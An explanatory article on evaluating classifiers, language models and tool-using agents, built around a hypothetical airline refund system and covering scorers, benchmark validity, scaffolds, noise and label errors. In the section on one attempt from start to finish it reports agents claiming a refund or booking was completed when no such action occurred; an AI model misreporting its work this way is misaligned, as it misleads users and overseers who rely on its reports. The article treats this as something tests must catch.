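# How testing differs for classifiers, language models and AI agents: what is measured and how the tests are validated

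## Three kinds of system and the parts of a test

Testing an AI system means giving it tasks, deciding whether it did them properly and reporting how often it did. Companies test systems before releasing them to customers, researchers use tests to compare systems, and regulators treat the results as evidence about risk. The procedure developed around classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a few categories. An engineer tests a classifier by comparing its answers with an answer key. This procedure suits language models, which write text, poorly because one question can have any number of good replies. Agents are language models that work toward a goal over many steps by calling software tools and reacting to the results. The procedure suits them even less because much of what matters about their work happens in files and databases.

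*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same progression. Conventional software testing assumes that someone can specify correct behaviour well enough to tell it from incorrect behaviour. That assumption already holds less well for language models. With agents, testers have to judge a whole course of action involving tools, memory and a changing environment, rather than a single prediction.

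### An airline's refund requests

A hypothetical airline receives several thousand emails a day, some of them asking for refunds. One is from a passenger who wants back the 240 euros she paid for a flight the airline cancelled.

The airline's first system is a fixed classifier, a trained model that assigns each input one label from a set list, usually with a score. Given the text of an email, it returns "refund request" or "other", with a number such as 0.93 for how strongly the model favours that label. The answer is correct if it matches the label an employee gave the same email. All the human judgement happens when the employee labels the emails, so the test only has to compare labels and count the matches.

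A language model then drafts the reply, which an employee checks and sends. The model receives the email, the airline's refund policy and a prompt (the written instructions that tell a model what to do). It produces free-form text, for which many different answers, short or long, can be correct. A warm and fluent reply is still wrong if it promises the money in two days when the policy specifies fourteen. The airline therefore has to specify that a good reply gives the right amount and deadline, makes no promise the policy doesn't support, and has a tone the airline finds acceptable. Microsoft's *Compare LLM and traditional ML evaluations*, a training page for developers, adds coherence, relevance and fit to the context, and notes that scoring such qualities often takes human judgement.

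The agent gets the same email along with access to the airline's systems. It can search bookings, read fare rules, check a passenger's identity, pay refunds and send messages. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. The output is a message to the passenger and a changed set of records. It is correct if 240 euros went to her card once, her booking now shows the refund, and nobody else's booking changed. If another passenger with a non-refundable ticket writes in because he has simply changed his plans, the agent should politely refuse and leave the payment records unchanged.

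*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. The comparison fits the airline, where a model that drafts excellent replies may still pay the wrong passenger once it has a payment tool.

### Five parts that every test has

For all their differences, the airline's three tests have the same parts. There is a system under test. There are tasks for it to do, and a scorer, which is whatever decides whether it did them: a label, a program, a model or a person. A summary figure boils the verdicts down to a number, and somebody draws a claim from that number. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US government's standards institute, likewise proposes one framework for statistical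 machine-learning models, language models and agentic systems. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

| Part | Classifier | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Trained model and the score at which it assigns a label | Model, prompt and settings | Model, the software around it, and its tools |
| Task | An email with an employee's label | An email, the refund policy and a list of what a good reply contains | An email, a booking database in a known starting condition, and the records the policy requires at the end |
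| Scorer | A comparison of two labels | A person, or a language model with written criteria | A program that inspects the database, often with a second scorer for the messages |
| Summary figure | Share of labels that are right, or share of refund requests found | Share of replies that pass, or an average rating | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Claim | "It finds nearly all refund requests" | "It drafts replies that staff can send" | "It settles refund requests according to policy" |

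The scorer row changes most across the columns. Comparing two labels takes a line of code and gives the right verdict if the labels are right, but a judgement about a draft reply can be mistaken. The task also gets larger, since an agent's task includes a small working copy of the airline.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, divide a test into its inputs, its inference method (how the model runs) and its grading logic, and point out that the first two affect the result before the model produces any output. A prompt in a format that the model did not meet in training can sharply lower its score, so the score describes the model as it was set up for the test.

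*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes the claim, shown in the bottom row, as a part of a test, along with the phenomenon, the task and the metric. Its example is GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. People want to know about multi-step mathematical reasoning (the phenomenon), but the test gives word problems with short answers (the tasks) and counts exact matches with the known answers (the metric).

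Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (published, reusable tests) from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and only 17.1% used a language model as a scorer. Much of the field avoided the difficulty of scoring free-form text by asking questions with one acceptable answer. That works for arithmetic but gives the airline little help in scoring a reply to an angry passenger.

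### One attempt from start to finish

Most of the terms for the parts of a test come from work on agents, but most also apply to simpler systems. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For the classifier, one labelled email is one task. A trial is one attempt at a task. An ordinary classifier returns the same label each time it sees the same email, so one trial is enough. Language models and agents vary from run to run, so testers repeat trials and report figures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

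Two layers of software surround the model during an agent's trial. The scaffold turns the model into an agent by supplying prompts, tools and memory and running the loop. The test harness runs the tests, records what happens and computes the scores. Anthropic calls these the "agent harness" and the "evaluation harness". *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" alone for the scaffold, so the word by itself in a test report can refer to either layer.

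In a trial of the refund agent, the test harness loads a copy of the booking database that contains the cancelled flight and the payment of 240 euros, and it delivers the passenger's email. The scaffold passes the email and a list of tools to the model. The model outputs a call to the booking search, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the record. This loop continues through the fare rules, the identity check, the payment and the message to the passenger. Meanwhile, the harness writes the transcript, the full record of the trial with its tool calls and intermediate results. When the agent stops, the scorer checks the end state, which is the condition of the environment once the trial is over. The environment is everything the agent acts on, in this case the database and the mailbox. The harness then restores the database so that the next trial does not begin with the refund already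 paid.

An agent's transcript can disagree with the end state, which Anthropic's guide calls the outcome. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent can fail in the same way by writing that the money is on its way when it never called the payment tool. The scorer therefore has to check the agent's claim against the end state. A drafting model might write exactly the same sentence and deserve full marks, since its task is only to write the message and an employee will make the payment.

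One task can have several scorers. The guide describes a test in which a support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. A language model with written criteria judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. A program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another scorer checks the transcript for identity verification, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message, and a fourth limits the conversation to ten turns. If an agent refunds the right amount but skips identity verification, the tester decides whether it fails, and that decision affects the final score.

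### Measuring a system and validating a test

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 80% of its trials. We still need to ask what the test measured about the agent and how we know the test is sound. The second question concerns the emails, the copy of the database and the scorer. Running more trials of the same test will not answer it, because a flawed test can give precise, repeatable results that are wrong.

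Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made exact reproduction impossible. After fixes to the test, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The first score clearly understated what the model could do, but because the scaffold changed along with the test, we can't tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from fairer scoring and how much from a better agent.

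Three terms describe ways a test can be sound. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability people say it measures. Bean and colleagues trace this idea to psychological testing. The other two terms come from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the system did the task.

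The airline's tests can fail on each kind of validity. If every refund request in the classifier's test set has the word "refund" in its subject line, the test measures whether the classifier can spot that word, and its construct validity is poor. If the agent's test consists largely of requests that it ought to refuse, an agent that does nothing may pass, as Zhu and colleagues found on a real airline benchmark, and the test lacks task validity. If the scorer only searches the agent's last message for "refunded", it will pass an agent that paid nobody, and the test lacks outcome validity. For Zhu and colleagues, task validity means that ability matches success at the task, and outcome validity means that success matches the scorer's verdict. If either is missing, the score no longer supports a conclusion about the ability.

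The way to check that a test is sound depends on the system. For the classifier, the airline can ask a second employee to label a sample of the emails and see how often the two agree. When an automated scorer grades the draft replies, *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. For agents, Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known working answer that passes every scorer and so proves that the task is possible. It also says that a success rate of zero over many trials is more likely to mean a broken task than an incapable agent.

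Test makers often skip this work, or at least don't report it. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. Testing practice has also changed considerably since 2024. Still, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

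"Validation" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard, validation means checking that a product meets the requirements of its intended use, and verification means checking that it meets its specification. Both are judgements about the product, and the outline lists the validity of the testing approach as a separate term. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation set" to mean data for tuning a model during development.

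### Where the three kinds overlap

The airline's systems are more clearly separated by type than most real ones. Every agent of this kind contains a language model, and many products built on language models contain classifiers. *Building effective agents* describes a common design called routing, in which a first step sorts customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and sends each to its own process. Either a traditional classifier or a language model can do the sorting. The guide also describes products in which one model answers the user while another screens incoming messages for inappropriate content, which is also classification.

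The form of a system's output, more than the technology inside, determines which kind of test applies. A language model that may answer only "refund request" or "other" does a classifier's job, and the airline can score it against labels. However, the model's answer to the same email may vary, which complicates testing. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting support requests with a language model, includes a measure of how consistently the model classifies similar tickets.

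Chaining the systems together also changes what their scores mean. If the classifier finds 95% of refund requests and the agent correctly settles 90% of those that reach it, the airline correctly settles about 86% of all refund requests, a figure that neither test measures.

Classifiers are also used inside tests. An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' replies, and a judge that answers only pass or fail is a classifier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge with the two rates that doctors use for a diagnostic test: sensitivity, the share of correct replies that it passes, and specificity, the share of incorrect replies that it fails. A judge that passes every reply has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, and it gives every model a score of 100%.

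Real judges err less crudely, but often in one direction. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) checked responses against lists of required elements. It rejected 0.1% of the elements that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. With this judge, the airline would rarely fail a good draft but would overlook about one in ten missing refund deadlines. Weak drafting models omit more, so these errors would raise their scores the most.

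## What exactly is being tested: model, prompt, tools and environment

An old test score may no longer apply if an engineer changes anything in a system's set-up that can affect its output, even if the product keeps its name. For the airline's classifier, testers need to hold only three things fixed: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the preprocessing that turns an email into the model's input, and the threshold (the score at which an email counts as a refund request).

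Suppose the preprocessing keeps only the first 300 words of each email. If a passenger describes her ruined holiday at length and asks for her money back in the last line, the request is cut off and her email gets the label "other". An engineer who raises the limit to 600 words can change that label without changing the model. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also relabels every email that scored in between.

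The drafting model has a longer list, and the airline does not control everything on it.

### Prompt wording and crude answer matching

Researchers testing earlier language models reported that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout could shift scores substantially. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) traced much of this variation to the scoring method. Many tests extract a model's answer with a fixed pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. If one prompt leads the model to write "Answer: B" and another leads it to write "The correct option is B", the pattern matches only the first, so the score drops even though the model chose the same option both times.

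The paper compared such patterns with an LLM judge that read the whole response. For Gemma-2.0, the standard deviation of scores across prompts was 0.28 with pattern matching and 0.005 with the judge. Leniency probably doesn't explain the judge's steadier scores. A judge that accepted everything would also give steady scores, but better-designed patterns gave similarly steady ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, found something similar with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four popular software packages for running the test use different prompts, and their default temperature (the setting that controls randomness) ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, those differences were not statistically significant,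 and scores varied about as much between runs with the same set-up.

These results concern questions with one right answer. The airline's prompt affects the content of a reply as well as its form, because an instruction to "be generous with upset passengers" can change what the model promises. The airline should therefore treat a new prompt as a new system and repeat its tests.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

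A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a raw score *z*, and the software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two candidates have raw scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and about 88% and 12% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software takes the candidate with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

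Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a language model's outputs repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 guide that they still vary, and gives batching as one cause. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the last digits of the result. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, this small difference can decide which one the model generates, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

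An agent has more chances to diverge between runs, since one different word in a search can bring back a different record. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software problems from real projects, using three models and two scaffolds. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Testers can repeat trials to estimate a margin of error for such scores.

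### Reasoning budgets and providers

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and testers can set how much. More reasoning generally raises scores and costs more, so the network's guide recommends reporting the setting. A limit on output length can cancel the gain in scores. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA-Diamond properly, and some companies that serve the model allow fewer.

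Anyone can download an open model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others refused requests because too many had arrived. One way of accessing gpt-oss did not pass the reasoning setting to the model, so "low", "medium" and "high" all performed the same. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after the allowed retries. In its regular testing, it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

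The format in which a program sends its requests can also affect a model's score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with MiniMax's own request format than with the common one that most providers accept.

### The dispute over chatbots' election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and an AI company disagreed about which system the nonprofit's test had measured. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races. Dewey Digital ran the test for the nonprofit, using questions exactly as Google's autocomplete suggested them. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated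 or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, NPR reported in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

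Anthropic's explanation is plausible because the two interfaces can have different protections. The election measures Anthropic has listed include "prompt modifications" on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and, for the developer interface, audits of how customers use the model. Companies had made a similar argument around the 2024 election. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that representatives of Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to best reflect the companies' work on voter information. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said the company's election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first.

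Most voters who ask Claude about an election use the website or app, so results from those matter most for the nonprofit's warning to voters. If the error rates there are as high as on the developer interface, inactive safeguards can't explain them. The cleanest check would be to ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day, because correct answers about deadlines and candidates change as an election approaches. Results from the developer interface are still relevant to products that other companies build on Claude. If the airline built its drafting tool through that interface, it could not assume the tool had the chatbot's safeguards.

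### The scaffold's share of an agent's score

The refund agent depends on all these settings and on the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, both from 2025. Scaffolds differ in their prompts and, more importantly, in their tools. A model that can search a whole project for a function name can find the function more easily than one that must open the files one at a time.

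Some scaffolds also make decisions that a reader of the score would credit to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) maps who makes each important decision in a test, including whether to retry a failed request, remove duplicates or fetch further pages of results, and when to submit the answer. In one test of the method, a language model proposed such maps from the source code of three scaffolds. It classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly in each of three runs.

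Suppose the airline's payment service times out and the refund agent, with no confirmation that the money went through, sends the payment again. If the scaffold blocks duplicate payments, the passenger gets 240 euros and the trial succeeds. If it doesn't, she gets 480 euros. The airline can fairly credit the success to the model and scaffold together, but it shouldn't conclude that the model handles timeouts correctly, because the same model could overpay passengers in a scaffold without the block.

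Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but recommends using the leading commercial products to find out how much the best systems can do. Adapting the scaffold to each model makes direct comparison harder, and the tester may end up tuning the scaffold to the test itself. According to the network's guide, prompts and settings can also vary with the purpose of the test, but scoring should be the same for every model.

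To limit that kind of tuning, the guide suggests dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploration, perhaps 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. If an engineer rewrites the refund agent's prompt after reading about a failed refund, that refund should not count in the published result.

Many tests of customer-service agents also use a second language model to play the customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. For example, an airline agent that forgets to ask for a booking number would do well if the simulated passenger gives it in the first message, but fail if the passenger mentions it only when asked. So the tester has to fix the simulated customer's model and instructions as well as the agent's.

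### Computing resources and time limits

An agent that installs software and runs programs can run out of memory on the tester's machine, which doesn't happen when a language model only answers a question. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much this matters on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents do technical work by typing commands. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing system.

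Much of the problem came from how the system enforced the benchmark's recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a container, the sealed-off computing space in which an agent works, as soon as it exceeded the recommendation. The leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it briefly. The engineers then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, ranging from the strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

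Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. System failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than random variation, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, system failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points while successes rose by almost 4, because agents could solve tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

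One task was to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, to data. Some AI models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, which used up the memory under tight limits before the agent had written any solution code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with the standard library. The memory limit therefore helped determine which model looked better at the task.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the available memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Its engineers also saw success rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they did not measure this formally. They advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented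 and matched. Their evidence comes mainly from Claude models, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other models.

The refund agent needs little memory, but it needs the booking system to respond. With a limit of ninety seconds per request, a temporary slowdown on the test server could cause several refunds to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can allow for these differences only if testers write the settings down. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's files, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

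They then examined twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight about agents and four about static tests such as sets of mathematics questions. They looked for five kinds of information: the exact benchmark and version, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of failures by type. They scored each kind 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 1 if fully disclosed. The mean score was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and none identified its environment precisely enough for others to be sure of using the same one. Several gave a label for a software image, but the label's owner can later attach it to different contents.

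Much of the gap between the agent papers' average score and the static papers' comes from cost, where the agent papers average 0 and the static papers 0.5, and from how precisely the papers identify the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent average is pulled down by the category for scaffold and environment, which doesn't apply to static tests. But by their own scores, removing that category would lower the agent average slightly, to about 0.36.

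The audit is a pilot, and a single auditor did the scoring in one pass. Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. For example, the AgentBench paper got full marks for reporting its model settings and the original SWE-bench paper got half, although both state how they sampled answers and how many attempts they allowed, and neither names the software that ran its open models. Changing one such score would not close the gap between the two groups, but twelve papers are too few to represent the whole field. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a careful experiment can score badly if its paper leaves out details.

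Companies sometimes change which version of a model a name refers to, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the test as well as the model's name.

### Where official guidance draws the line

The network's July 2026 guide covers automated tests of language models but not agentic evaluations. It says that its practices also apply to many agent tests, but that agents raise further problems of reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration (a sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can act without affecting real systems). It refers testers to other documents on these problems, including NIST AI 800-2, a US guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and the work on agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues.

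NIST published AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers both language models and agent systems, and its practices are voluntary. In July the network's guide still linked to that initial draft.

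## Scoring a classifier against known labels

How far the airline can trust its classifier's score depends mostly on the steps that come before the comparison of labels.

Suppose employees have labelled 10,000 emails. An engineer splits them at random into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, keeping each passenger's emails in the same set so that the training set doesn't contain near-copies of test emails. She fits the model's weights on the training emails, then runs the trained model on the validation emails to pick a threshold, for example the highest one that still finds 80% of the refund requests. Finally, she runs the classifier once on the test emails and reports the result.

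She can't report the validation score instead, because she tried many thresholds and kept the one that did best on those 1,000 emails. Part of that threshold's success is luck that won't carry over to new emails. The test set gives a fair score because none of her choices depended on it. A second score would not be fair in the same way if she adjusted the classifier after seeing the first and reused the same test set.

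When labelled emails are scarce, engineers often use cross-validation. They divide the emails into, for example, five parts and train five times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it. The average of the five scores describes the training method more than any single classifier it produces. An engineer who uses that average to choose between methods still needs emails that played no part in the cross-validation for the final score.

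### Four counts from 1,000 emails

The airline's test set contains 100 refund requests and 900 other emails. The classifier flags 120 emails as refund requests, and 80 of those flags are right. A confusion matrix sets the true labels against the classifier's answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

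The usual summary figures all come from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all emails with the right label: (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are refund requests: 80 / 120 = 67%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of refund requests that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other emails that it flags by mistake: 40 / 900 = 4.4%.

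A classifier that never flags anything scores 90% for accuracy on this test, because 900 of the 1,000 emails are not refund requests, but its recall is zero. Accuracy alone is therefore not very informative when one label is much more common than the other. The airline has to decide which errors matter, because a missed request leaves a passenger waiting for her money, while a false flag takes an employee a few seconds to dismiss.

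Precision also depends on how common refund requests are. Suppose their share falls from 10% to 2% in a quiet month, and the classifier stays the same. Of 10,000 emails, 200 are now refund requests, and it finds 160 of them. It also flags 4.4% of the other 9,800, or about 436. Of its 596 flags, 160 are right, so precision drops to about 27%, even though accuracy rises slightly, to 95%.

The same arithmetic can make a classifier's precision look higher in a test than it will be in use. If the engineer builds a test set that is half refund requests, to have plenty of them, the precision comes out at 95%. She can still use the recall and false-positive rate from that test, but she has to recalculate precision for the mix of emails the airline gets.

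### Scores, thresholds and calibration

All these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering the threshold would find more refund requests but also cause more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The airline's current setting is one point on the curve, with 80% recall and a 4.4% false-positive rate.

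The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen refund request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other email. If three refund requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two other emails score 0.6 and 0.1, the refund request has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

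The area compares refund requests with other emails in pairs, so it stays the same when refund requests become rarer. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but nearly three-quarters of a classifier's flags can be wrong in the quiet month even when its area is excellent.

A classifier can rank emails well even when its scores are inaccurate as probabilities. It is calibrated if about 90% of the emails it scores near 0.9 are refund requests, about 60% of those near 0.6, and so on. To check this, an engineer sorts the test emails into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the actual share of refund requests. Halving every score of a calibrated classifier would leave its ROC curve unchanged, but the classifier would no longer be calibrated.

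Calibration matters when people use the score itself, for example if the airline sends every email that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to an employee. It also depends on how common refund requests are. Suppose 10% of emails are refund requests, and so are half of the emails that score 0.5. If the overall share falls to 2% and nothing else changes, only about 16% of the emails with that score will be refund requests.

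None of these measurements can be made if the classifier returns only labels, such as "refund request" or "other". Its results give a single point in the ROC diagram, and there are no probabilities to check.

### What a held-out score guarantees

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes held-out testing as a kind of contract about a model's average performance on future data of the same kind. If the test measures an accuracy *p* on *n* emails, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 94% accuracy on 1,000 emails, that is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

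The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the guarantee holds equally well for a huge neural network and a list of keywords. The guarantee requires that the classifier was finished before the test, that the test emails were drawn independently from the emails the airline will receive, and that their labels are right. A thousand emails about the same snowstorm carry much less information than a thousand spread over a year. The margin is wider for figures based on fewer emails. Recall here is based on only 100 refund requests, so its margin is about 8 points.

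The guarantee covers an average over one population, so it may not hold for passengers who write in Portuguese or for the airline's new partner company.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a small share of wrong labels can substantially distort a classifier's test scores. Suppose employees mislabel 3% of the airline's test emails at random. A classifier that is truly right 94% of the time will then appear to be right about 91% of the time, a difference larger than the margin of 1.5 points. Measured recall falls further, from 80% to about 64%, because about 27 ordinary emails are now labeled as refund requests. The classifier correctly ignores nearly all of them, but each one it ignores is counted as a miss.

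Label errors of this size are common even in famous test sets. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and researchers have used its 50,000 "validation" images as a test set for over a decade. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all of them. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images fitted more than one category, and 3.8% fitted none.

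With the new labels, the accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's original labels, barely changed from 91.3%. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that can read images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, which cut EVA-02's lead from about 19 points to 14. A likely reason is that classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned the patterns in its labels, including the mistakes. The relabelling could also have slightly favoured general-purpose models, because the annotators saw suggestions from such models in a later round of checks.

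*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Correcting ImageNet's errors left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first under the original labels fell to 29th under the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first.

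Wrong labels are also more common among the examples that look hardest. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Judged against Volkov and colleagues' labels, 61% of these images were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone looking for hard images would want.

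This is a problem for researchers who make harder tests by keeping the examples that current models get wrong. Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet for ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, had no correct label among the accepted answers. The damage can be avoided. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones. About 10% of the labels Guo sampled there were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

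The airline can use the same pattern to find its own mistakes. A second employee should first read the 60 test emails on which the classifier and the employees disagree, then a random sample of those on which they agree. If she corrects labels only where the classifier seemed to fail, the score can rise but not fall. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is good. When experts working with Northcutt and colleagues checked ImageNet images that an automatic search had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, most often because a second label also fitted the image.

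### Groups that the average hides

Even when the labels are correct, an overall score can hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose 90 of the airline's 100 refund requests are in English and ten are in Portuguese. If the classifier finds 78 of the English requests and two of the Portuguese ones, its overall recall is still 80%, but its recall for Portuguese requests is only 20%.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a medical classifier that had 89% accuracy but only 10% recall for men with a high body-mass index, so it missed about 90% of the men in this group who had the condition. Accuracy was high because few men in the group had it. The group's AUC was 0.77, which suggests that the classifier often ranked sick patients above healthy ones but that its threshold was poorly suited to this group. The recall figure is uncertain by about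 10 percentage points either way.

Reporting results by group helps only if the right groups are chosen. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing image classifiers, also checks combinations of demographic traits and context, because a model can do well on each separately but badly on them in combination. It reports the accuracy of the worst group alongside the average.

Dividing the test set into finer groups leaves fewer examples in each. If the classifier finds two of ten Portuguese requests, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, therefore flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It warns that failing to detect a gap in a tiny group is not evidence that there is no gap. The same applies to the airline, which needs to collect more Portuguese emails.

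Group differences can also make the choice of threshold a political dispute. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs with software that suggests a match when two faces are similar enough. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this software for the Home Office and found false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

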